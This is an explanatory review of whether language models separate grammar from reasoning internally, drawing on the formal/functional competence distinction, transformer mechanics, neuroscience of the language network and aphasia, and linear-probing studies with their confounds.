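# Do language models separate linguistic form from reasoning internally, and does it matter for interpretability?

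## What it would mean for a model to separate language from reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the beginning "The keys to the cabinet were in the drawer until Ben moved them to the box, so the keys to the cabinet now", a good model continues with "are in the box". Choosing "are" is a matter of grammar, because the verb must agree with the plural subject "keys" even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Choosing "box" requires inference, because English grammar also permits "drawer", which can only be ruled out by keeping track of what Ben did. A model could make either mistake without the other, by writing "are in the drawer", which is grammatical but false, or "is in the box", which is true but ungrammatical.

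In people, language and reasoning rely on largely different brain regions. A language model learns both from the same text, without being explicitly trained to separate them. Over the past few years, cognitive scientists and researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have tested whether models learn to separate the two anyway.

### Formal and functional competence

Much of this research borrows its terms from a review by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* uses *formal linguistic competence* to mean getting the form of language right. This includes phonology, which governs what could be a word, so "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. Morphology governs how pieces of words combine, allowing "Obama-less-ness" but not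 "Obama-ness-less". Syntax governs how words form sentences, as in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where "is" would be an error. Lexical semantics governs the use of words according to their meaning, which includes knowing that a spaniel is a kind of dog.

*Functional linguistic competence* is the use of language to do things that also need abilities from outside language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four of these:

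- Formal reasoning covers logic and mathematics, such as working out that 86 + 15 is 101. (Despite its name, it belongs to functional competence.)
- World knowledge covers facts and common sense, for instance that pumpkins are typically orange.
- Situation modelling means keeping track of the people, things and events in a text. "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." fails here, although each sentence is fine alone.
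- Social reasoning means working out what others believe and want. If Ben moved the keys while their owner was out, the owner will look in the drawer.

Some kinds of meaning count as formal and others as functional. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, because the brain's language regions respond to both. They count general conceptual knowledge, which a person can also apply to a picture, as functional. This makes the spaniel example formal and the pumpkin example functional, which is reasonable for a brain that has seen pumpkins but seems a little arbitrary for a system that learned both facts from text. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on multiword expressions, offers a rough test for doubtful cases: formal rules change from one language to the next, whereas a bilingual person uses the same functional skills in both.

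The distinction was meant to guard against inferring that a fluent system must be good at thinking, or that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. In one of the review's examples, models handled the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could struggle to conclude that the semantics was better when told that the syntax was better.

Some evidence also suggests that models acquire the two competences at different times. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model through its training and found that the grammatical acceptability of its text rose sharply between 5 and 13 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching jump. The distinction, which comes from neuroscience, therefore has some basis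 in how models learn. But this is weak evidence that the two competences use separate parts of the model, since an ability can develop later and still use the same parts.

### The conjecture about separate mechanisms

Mahowald and colleagues argued that a model would need both competences to use language as people do, and conjectured that this "could require the emergence of separate mechanisms" for the two inside the model. They based the conjecture on how the human brain is organised and on the models of the day, which wrote fluent English but reasoned unreliably. They granted that, in theory, a system without such a division could behave in the same way.

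They described two ways a model can be divided into parts. With *architectural modularity*, designers build the parts in, for example by pairing a language model with a calculator or a separate memory. With *emergent modularity*, the division arises in training without anyone specifying it. Some designs combine the two. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Designers build the blocks, and training usually determines what each one does. Ordinary models have no built-in boundary between formal and functional competence, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out, so any boundary in them must have emerged in training.

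The review called functional competence "spotty", partly because GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers well but not three-digit ones. That verdict was out of date by late 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

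This progress makes the conjecture easier to test. When models reasoned badly, a failure to find separate mechanisms would have been consistent with the conjecture, since the lack of a division could explain the poor reasoning. Now that some models both use language and reason well, the conjecture predicts a division inside them, and finding a capable model without one would be evidence against it. Finding a division would be weaker evidence for the conjecture, because the division could be a by-product of training that the model would do equally well without.

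Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model separates language from reasoning, so researchers have to examine its internals. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, observed that a person who has lost language through brain damage can still show thought by composing music, whereas a language model has to take every test of reasoning through language. A wrong answer may therefore come from a failure of either language or reasoning, and a model may also answer correctly by using a verbal pattern in the question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) nevertheless argues from behaviour that models have no modular reasoning ability, because such an ability would give much steadier results when the context changes. This inference seems weak. A separate reasoning part would still depend on the rest of the model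 to parse the question, and awkward wording could cause errors at that stage.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, the *internal state* at that position. The state then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, each of which contains two kinds of parts.

*Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions. In the sentence about the keys, a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. A *feed-forward block* works on one position at a time. It computes many intermediate numbers, called *neurons*, by taking weighted sums of the state and applying a simple non-linear function to each. It then combines the neurons into an output the same size as the state. A *unit* is a single number in any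 of these lists, so a neuron is one kind of unit.

Heads and feed-forward blocks add to the state and do not replace it. If $x_\ell$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell,$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_\ell$ the output of the feed-forward block. Unrolled over all layers, this means that every part receives the sum of what the earlier parts have produced. Whatever the model has worked out about grammar and whatever it has worked out about Ben end up in the same list of numbers.

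After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The main phase of training uses *next-token prediction*, in which an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more likely. Developers usually add further training that rewards good answers, which changes the weights but not the architecture.

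To write, the system picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop matters for reasoning because information within the network only moves upward through the layers. Attention heads can use states from earlier positions, but only those from layers below their own. A result that first appears at the top can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a written token.

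### Three things "separate" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model separates language from reasoning if grammar depends on some heads and neurons and inference depends on others. This is *separation by component*. Researchers test for it by *ablation*, which means disabling part of a model to see what fails. They may set the part's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Hanna and colleagues warn against using zero. A part's output is seldom zero in normal operation, so a failure may only show that the rest of the model received a state unlike any in training. Using the value from a matched sentence, such as one that begins "The key to the cabinet", avoids this problem. The model is separate by component for this pair of tasks if disabling one set of neurons changes "are" to "is" but leaves "box" unchanged, and disabling another set changes "box"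 but not "are".

*Separation by direction* is separation within the state itself. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers. A model could record whether the subject is plural along one direction and where the keys are along another, using the same units for both. In a looser form of separation, states from grammatical tasks might gather in one region of the space and states from reasoning tasks in another. Researchers usually study this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

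*Separation by stage* means that a model processes linguistic form and reasons at different depths. For instance, early layers might parse the sentence and later ones draw the inference. Researchers look for this separation by probing or ablating the model layer by layer.

A model can separate language from reasoning in one of these senses and mix them in another. Suppose a model's state has only two units. Let $g$ be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if singular, and let $r$ be +1 if the keys (or the key) are in the box and −1 if they are in the drawer. Unit 1 holds $g + r$ and unit 2 holds $g - r$.

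| Subject | Place | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | box | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| plural | drawer | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| singular | box | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| singular | drawer | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The sum of the units is always $2g$ and gives the grammar. The difference, unit 1 minus unit 2, is always $2r$ and gives the place. These two directions are perpendicular and separate the properties perfectly, so a probe could read either one without error whatever the value of the other. Setting unit 1 to zero makes both the sum and the difference zero in the top and bottom rows, so the model loses the verb and the place together, while the middle rows don't change. Zeroing unit 2 does the same to the middle rows. Neither unit encodes only grammar or only inference, so an experimenter who relied on ablating units one at a time would report that the model does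 not separate them at all.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the feed-forward neurons that matter most to each of 46 tasks in six models. The neurons for language were largely different from those for several kinds of reasoning, but both were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. The models therefore separate language from reasoning by component, with little separation by stage. The main difference by stage is that a substantial number of language neurons were also in the early layers, where the reasoning neurons were missing.

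Even within one sense of separation, the answer can depend on the measure. Hanna and colleagues studied *circuits*, small parts of a model that can carry out a task when the rest is disabled. Circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few connections, which is evidence against a single language system inside the model. But these circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed reasoning tasks, which suggests they are somewhat related. A claim that models do or do not separate language from reasoning is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense and the measure.

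Many models now write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning before the answer. Whether a model separates language from reasoning matters to anyone who reads this text to learn how the model reached its answer. If the parts that produce good sentences are distinct from the parts that draw inferences, readers cannot judge the inference by the fluency of the text, and a smooth explanation could accompany a step that the model carried out differently or skipped. If the same parts do both, the wording may be a better clue, though hardly a guarantee, because the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers and holds far more information than the one token it produces. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that readers can only determine whether reasoning in plain English looks plausible. Yet the model also takes the written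 steps as input, so they can help it reach the answer even when they describe the process badly.

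## What brain imaging and aphasia show about language and reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues based their conjecture about models partly on the organisation of the human brain. The evidence for that organisation comes mainly from brain scans, which show where activity rises during a task, and from people with *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage. When damage removes one ability and spares another, the two abilities *dissociate*. If other patients show the reverse pattern, the dissociation is *double*, and one task being harder cannot explain it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson state their conclusion from such work in the title of a 2024 article, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*.

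### Finding the language network

Most of the scans use functional MRI, which detects the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active brain tissue. To find the regions that handle language, researchers scan a person reading sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and then pronounceable non-words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve seeing letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning. The regions that respond more to the sentences make up that person's *language network*. Researchers call this kind of comparison a *localizer* and have since adapted it to language models.

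*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews what this method has found. The core of the network consists of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. Its exact position varies from person to person, which is a problem for older studies that averaged many brains together, because the same point can be a language area in one person and part of a neighbouring system in another. A localizer avoids this by finding the network in each person first, so researchers can measure how those regions respond to other tasks.

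The language network does not seem to be an artifact of the stimuli used to find it. Comparing normal speech with reversed speech picks out the same regions, as does comparing a native language with an unfamiliar one. Researchers can even recover the network without comparing conditions, by grouping regions whose activity rises and falls together.

The brain's language network responds when people listen, read or watch sign language, and when they speak or type. It is sensitive to the sound patterns of words, to their meanings and to grammar, and no area within it seems to handle grammar alone. Even a nonsense sentence such as "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" produces a stronger response than a list of non-words. These abilities are roughly what Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence. However, a connected passage produces no stronger a response than a series of unrelated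 sentences, so other parts of the brain probably fit events together into a story.

Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language network responds little or not at all to music, arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code or memory tasks. None of the non-linguistic tasks they compare produces even half the response that language does. Judging the meaning of pictures produces some activity in the network, but people with severe aphasia can still make these judgments normally, so the activity is probably not needed for the task.

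The *multiple demand network*, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, including arithmetic and computer code. Damage to it is associated with a decline in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The *theory of mind network* responds during social reasoning, such as working out where someone will look for their keys. Neither network responds much when people simply read or hear sentences.

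### Logical reasoning without the language network

Logic is a good place to look for an exception because its premises and conclusions usually come in sentences, and many philosophers have thought that people reason in language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 adults, with a different subset performing each of three tasks. Each task had a similar control condition that needed less reasoning.

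In the induction task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to infer the rule over eight problems. The researchers then revealed the rule and had them apply it to two more lists as a control. In the second task, people judged whether the conclusion of a syllogism followed from its two premises. An easy syllogism might have the premises "If the box is red, it is not empty" and "The box is red", and the conclusion "The box is not empty". A harder one keeps the first premise but requires people to reason backwards, from "The box is empty" to "The box is not red". In half the syllogisms, non-words replaced the content words. In the third task, matrix reasoning, people looked for the odd one out among four geometric patterns, and in the control version they could spot it at a glance.

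| Task | People | Harder condition | Control | Change in language network | Change in multiple demand network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 17 | infer a rule | apply a known rule | +0.26 | clear increase |
| Syllogisms | 23 | reason backwards | reason forwards | −0.04 | none detected |
| Matrix reasoning | 17 | find an abstract pattern | spot an odd shape | +0.15 | clear increase |

The numbers for the language network are differences in percent signal change. For comparison, reading sentences raised its response by 1.55 over reading non-words. The effect of induction was statistically significant but only about a sixth as large, and the network responded no more to induction than to reading non-words. The other two effects were not statistically significant.

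The language network responded strongly to the syllogisms, since people had to read them, but no more strongly to those that people found measurably harder. Easy syllogisms also need some logic, so this comparison would not detect a contribution that was equal in both conditions. But syllogisms produced about as much activity as ordinary sentences of similar length, so there is little sign that the network did any extra work. Kean and colleagues suggest that the language network parses the sentences and passes the result to a reasoning system, though they acknowledge that functional MRI could miss a brief use of language.

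They then tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), both with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas. Neither could reliably work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", and both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Yet S.A. inferred 19 of 25 rules in a paper version of the induction task and G.S. inferred 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard matrix test they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, around two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

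Two patients is a small sample, but people with such severe aphasia are rare, and even one clear case is strong evidence against the view that reasoning requires grammar. S.A.'s brain could have reorganised during his 33 years with aphasia, but G.S. had had aphasia for only about two years. A more important limitation is that neither man attempted the syllogisms, which are verbal, so the only evidence they provide about deduction comes from the matrix test, which mixes deduction with induction.

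### Human reasoning is not one system

Induction and matrix reasoning both engaged the multiple demand network, but deduction did not. Kean and colleagues searched the whole brain and found that the harder syllogisms activated frontal and parietal areas outside both the language network and the multiple demand network. Working out a rule from examples and checking whether a conclusion follows therefore seem to use partly different brain areas.

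It is less clear how much the brain networks used for deduction and induction differ. A related preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a network of frontal areas, distinct from the multiple demand network, that responds to deduction, induction, matrix problems, multiplication and division. On this account, induction uses two networks, one of which it shares with deduction.

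Evidence from brain damage also points to a network shared by different types of reasoning. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested analogy, deduction and matrix reasoning in 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain, and linked performance on all three to a single network in the right frontal lobe. This agrees with a separation between reasoning and the mostly left-sided language network, but it doesn't fit neatly with a sharp split between types of logical reasoning. There was still some division, since patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage only when the premises did not settle the answer.

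The evidence that reasoning uses several systems is stronger when we compare reasoning about different subjects. Social reasoning has its own network, and Kean, Fung and colleagues conclude in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* that reasoning about physical events depends neither on language nor solely on the multiple demand network. Researchers who look for one language part and one reasoning part in a model are therefore looking for a simpler division than the one in people.

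### Disrupting the brain with magnetic pulses

Scans cannot show whether a task needs the regions it activates. To test this, Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in parts of the brain. Each of the 15 participants had three sessions, with a different site targeted in each. One site was in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that many researchers associate with grammar. Another was in the medial frontal cortex, which earlier scans had linked to deduction. The third, a visual area at the back of the brain, was a control.

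Before and after the pulses, participants judged whether pairs of sentences described the same situation. In linguistic pairs, such as "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given Z by Y", they had to work out who did what to whom. In logical pairs, they had to work out whether two statements were equivalent. For instance, "If Y or X then not Z" is equivalent to saying that Z rules out both X and Y.

After pulses to Broca's area, accuracy fell by 5.3% on the linguistic pairs and rose by 12.1% on the logical ones, compared with accuracy before the pulses. After pulses to the medial frontal site, accuracy rose by 2.8% on the linguistic pairs and fell by 3.6% on the logical ones. The effect of the site depended on the task (p = 0.009), but the difference between the tasks was significant only for Broca's area. The study therefore supports only half of the double dissociation it was designed to find.

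Most of the difference at Broca's area came from people getting better at logic. Scores tended to rise with practice, so even a small fall in linguistic accuracy may be meaningful. Still, Coetzee and colleagues acknowledge that the pulses could have improved logical reasoning, which would imply that Broca's area is involved in it. They think this unlikely because pulses of this type usually inhibit activity. They were also surprised to find that pulses to the visual control site impaired judgments of grammar. In 12 of the 45 sessions, the equipment could not safely deliver pulses of the intended strength. The study is consistent with a separation between language and logic, but it is too small and its results are too mixed to add much support for one.

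Earlier patient research that Coetzee and colleagues cite provides better support for the missing half of the double dissociation. People with damage to the medial frontal cortex but no visible damage to Broca's area were poor at deduction, despite top scores on standard language tests. Together with the cases of S.A. and G.S., these results suggest that language and logic can each fail without the other, although the two sets of patients took different tests.

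### Evidence that language supports reasoning

Many people with aphasia reason poorly, even on tests without words. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 people who had a left-hemisphere stroke but no aphasia. The aphasic group scored 35% at arranging pictures into a story, compared with 61% for the others. At spotting what was missing from a picture, which needs less reasoning, the scores were 49% and 69%. After adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage, only the difference in arranging pictures was statistically significant.

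Baldo and colleagues take this as a sign that aphasia affects reasoning in particular, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The two gaps were 26 and 20 percentage points, and the fact that only one is significant does not show that they differ. By the test's norms, more of the aphasic group were significantly impaired at finding the missing part (19%) than at arranging the story (14%).

Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. It used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Among 81 patients with left-hemisphere strokes, those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 categories, while those without it completed 4.4. Performance correlated with speech comprehension (r = 0.46), but not significantly with fluency, naming or repetition.

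Gainotti (2021) reviews decades of similar findings in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*. In one study, people with aphasia could group pictures of fruit or of red things almost normally, but had much more trouble choosing the item that belonged to both groups, such as a cherry. Across several such studies, people who had trouble with non-verbal tasks also tended to have trouble with word meanings. Gainotti does not take this as proof that one causes the other.

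Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas with other functions, so a stroke can easily damage both. Two abilities may then decline together without either depending on the other. This is a good reason to give more weight to people who lose one ability and keep the other. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage, but that doesn't remove differences in its location. The adjustment may also not have fully corrected for size, since in the picture experiment the damage was on average more than four times as large in the aphasic group. Baldo and colleagues also allow that language and reasoning might use distinct but overlapping networks.

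Baldo and colleagues object that the patients in the single-case studies had mainly lost grammar. These patients could still understand many single words and probably still had inner speech, the silent talk that often accompanies thinking. Baldo and colleagues consider people who can neither understand nor produce meaningful language a better test. All seven such patients in the card-sorting experiment completed at most one category, but the results of the picture-story task were less uniform. One patient with this kind of aphasia scored 70%, above the average for the patients without aphasia.

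This objection also partly applies to S.A. and G.S. In MIT's *separating logic and language*, Kean says that their performance "really upends" the theory that people need linguistic capacities to infer symbolic rules. This seems right for grammar, and Baldo and colleagues agree that reasoning does not depend on it. But Kean and colleagues emphasise tests of sentence comprehension and grammar, which are weaker evidence about whether reasoning would survive the loss of word meanings.

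Researchers also test the role of inner speech in healthy people through *verbal interference* experiments, in which participants repeat syllables or irrelevant words while they solve a problem. Baldo and colleagues cite studies in which this disrupted reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm did, and others in which people reasoned better when they thought aloud. Kean and colleagues answer that the verbal and non-verbal distractions need to be equally difficult, which many studies do not establish. They add that repeating syllables mostly occupies areas for hearing and producing speech, which are separate from the language network. If so, interference could show that rehearsing sounds helps people without showing that they reason with words or grammar.

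The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Baldo and colleagues claim that language helps with difficult reasoning but explicitly deny that it is necessary. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people keep track of intermediate results, much as digits or diagrams can. They still disagree about whether language is part of the reasoning process or one of several external aids to it.

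### Is the language network real?

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that the language network looks compact partly because of how researchers study it. They expect language to appear spread across the brain in studies that use more natural conversation, fewer subtractions of one condition from another and less averaging. If they are right, the boundary between language and reasoning could be partly a product of the localizer.

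Fedorenko and colleagues have replied to these criticisms, some of which their original review already addressed. They agree that using language in real life involves many regions, including those for perception, movement, knowledge and reasoning, but their claim is about a core network that converts between words and meanings. They also prefer analyzing individual brains to averaging across groups, and they note that activity during natural listening reveals the same network without subtracting one condition from another. This answers the objection that the network is an artifact of the localizer. Whether everything outside the network should count as "not language" is partly a matter of definition, and they concede that linguists use "language" to include things the network does not cover, such as the structure of a conversation.

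Murphy and Woolnough made a different criticism in a 2024 letter, arguing that the language network is "topographically diverse" and that rapid syntactic inferences drive it. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, whose review had described some diversity at a fine scale, also replied to this criticism in *Reply to 'The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences'* (2024). Recordings from inside the brain suggest that some groups of cells respond to single words and others to longer phrases, but that these groups are scattered throughout the network. Such diversity would do little to undermine the network's separation from reasoning, since its parts can differ and still all be specialised for language.

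Some older imaging studies pose a more direct challenge because they placed deduction in or near Broca's area. In *Differential involvement of left prefrontal cortex in inductive and deductive reasoning*, Goel and Dolan (2004) scanned 16 people and found more activity during deduction than during induction in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language areas in this part of the brain sit next to areas with other functions, and that their positions vary between people. Without a localizer, researchers can't tell which system is active there. The same problem weakens the evidence from magnetic pulses, because Coetzee and colleagues chose their target in Broca's area using average coordinates from an earlier study rather than locating each participant's language network.

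### Learning to reason

All this evidence about separation comes from adult brains. An adult might reason without the language network but still have needed language to learn to reason. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed a similar idea, that children first talk through problems with adults, then talk to themselves, and finally turn that speech inwards.

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman, "Chelsea", who was born deaf and had almost no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. On a matrix test, she solved every item that required only matching a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. Baldo and colleagues see this as evidence that language supports reasoning. However, Chelsea had also missed schooling and decades of conversation, so it is hard to separate the effect of language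 itself from the effect of what people learn through it. Her parents reasoned normally with little schooling, but they still had six to nine years of it.

Studies of young children give mixed evidence on whether reasoning depends on language. Some researchers report that babies who cannot yet speak can reason by elimination, while others find that children fail simple versions of the same inference at two and a half. Those failures might mean that the inference depends on language, or only that the tasks demand too much attention and memory for young children. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the separation between language and logic is present in early childhood, and whether it follows from their different demands or is an accident of human evolution. They suggest that researchers could now study the second question in artificial neural networks.

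## Probing studies: what can be read from a model's internal states

Functional MRI measures brain cell activity only indirectly, but researchers can record every number in a language model's internal state exactly. They can then test, usually with a probe, whether the states a model forms while processing language differ from those it forms while reasoning.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's tenth layer records if a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They collect many sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, run the model on each sentence and save the state after the tenth layer. They usually take the state at the last token, because attention heads can bring information there from the whole sentence. They keep the model's weights fixed.

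The researchers then train the probe on most of the saved states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the state, $w$ is a list with one weight for each number in the state, and $b$ is a constant. It predicts "plural" if $s$ is positive and "singular" otherwise. Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary through the space of states, and training moves the boundary until as many sentences as possible fall on the correct side.

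Researchers judge a probe by its accuracy on sentences held out from training. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Doing this at every layer shows where in the model a linear probe can read the property.

### Language and arithmetic

In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) used this method to test whether models separate language from arithmetic, a simple form of reasoning. They gave six kinds of input to Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 to 9 billion weights.

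| Input | Example | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| General text in five languages | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | language |
| Questions with a number as the answer | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | language |
| Equations in digits | 3*1-2=? | arithmetic |
| The same equations in words | three times one minus two equals? | arithmetic |
| Equations containing a description | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | mixed |
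| School word problems | How many books does John have after getting two more? | mixed |

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. In Gemma, it separated the 700 language inputs from the 300 arithmetic inputs with 100% accuracy at every layer after the embedding, the first step that turns tokens into numbers.

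Kisako and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups were, using the *generalized discrimination value*, which compares distances within clusters with distances between them. A value of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 already means strong separation. The values were negative for most pairs of inputs at most layers. Equations written in words were about as far from general text as equations written in digits were.

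The spelled-out equations show that the classifier did not depend only on digits, and the questions about numbers show that it did not depend only on the type of answer. Its failure at the embedding does not rule out an explanation based on the tokens themselves, although Kisako and colleagues argue that it does. Most of the inputs ended in a question mark, and for those inputs the embedding at the last position contains information only about the question mark. One layer later, attention can bring in words such as "minus" and "equals", which would be enough to identify a spelled-out equation.

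The classifier placed both kinds of mixed input in the language region at every layer, and the distance measure showed that they formed their own clusters. If the model had a general region for arithmetic, one might expect its state to move there once it had parsed a word problem. Kisako and colleagues conclude that models have many arithmetic regions, each for a different task format.

A simpler explanation is that the clusters reflect the format of the input and reveal little about the reasoning. The same method separated equations in digits from equations in words with 100% accuracy, although both sets contained the same sums. It also perfectly separated general text from questions about numbers, both of which count as language here, but every input except the general text came with an instruction to answer only in numbers. Perfect separation can therefore occur when two inputs require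 the same reasoning, or no calculation.

The position of the word problems also doesn't rule out a distinct arithmetic step. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models first work out which expression a word problem calls for and then calculate it, even when they write no reasoning. The researchers confirmed this order by copying internal states from one run into another. A model could go through both stages without its state resembling the state for a bare equation.

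### Why perfect separation is easy to find

If two diagonally opposite corners of a square are labelled A and the other two are labelled B, no straight line can separate the As from the Bs. But if one corner is lifted off the page, a flat surface can separate them. With more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide the same number of points in more ways.

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how quickly this effect grows. Take $p$ points in $n$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and consider all $2^p$ ways to give each point one of two labels. The fraction that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

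$$c_{n,p} = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that this fraction is 1 whenever $p$ is no larger than $n$, and is still one half when $p$ is twice $n$. Kisako and colleagues had 1,000 inputs, and their models' states contain more than 3,000 numbers, so a flat boundary could probably have separated the inputs perfectly even if the labels had been random.

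A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would score only about 50% on new inputs. The 100% accuracy on held-out data therefore reflects a consistent difference between the language and arithmetic inputs, but it doesn't show which difference the probe is using. A state with thousands of numbers can record vocabulary, length, layout and much else, and a probe can use any of these that correlates with the label.

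*Control tasks* address part of this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

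Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible one was much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these controls are an unnatural task that favours pure memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but must always have the same tag in the control.

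Control tasks do not detect confounds, which is a bigger limitation for the question of language and reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the state genuinely encodes the target property. This seems too strong, because the classifier for language and arithmetic would easily beat a control with random labels, and we would still not know whether it had detected arithmetic or the word "equals".

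The same confound affects comparisons between types of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, which they treated as tests of deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own dataset, so the probe might only have identified the dataset. When they removed the part of the states that they could predict linearly from the dataset, number of answer options and response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

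Sahoo and colleagues' test cannot establish their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format. Each type of reasoning had its own dataset, so removing the information that identified the dataset also removed the information that identified the type of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction differently from induction. They acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. They also tried to change the model's reasoning by pushing its state from one cluster towards another. This worked no better than pushing it in random directions, but the test used at most 15 problems. Whether Qwen3-14B separates these types of reasoning remains open.

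### Grammar and meaning in minimal pairs

A better way to avoid confounds is to use *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one way. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell the acceptable sentence in such a pair from the unacceptable one. Some pairs tested formal competence in grammar, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Others tested conceptual knowledge, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". These conceptual pairs mostly test world knowledge, which is part of functional competence, but they require little reasoning.

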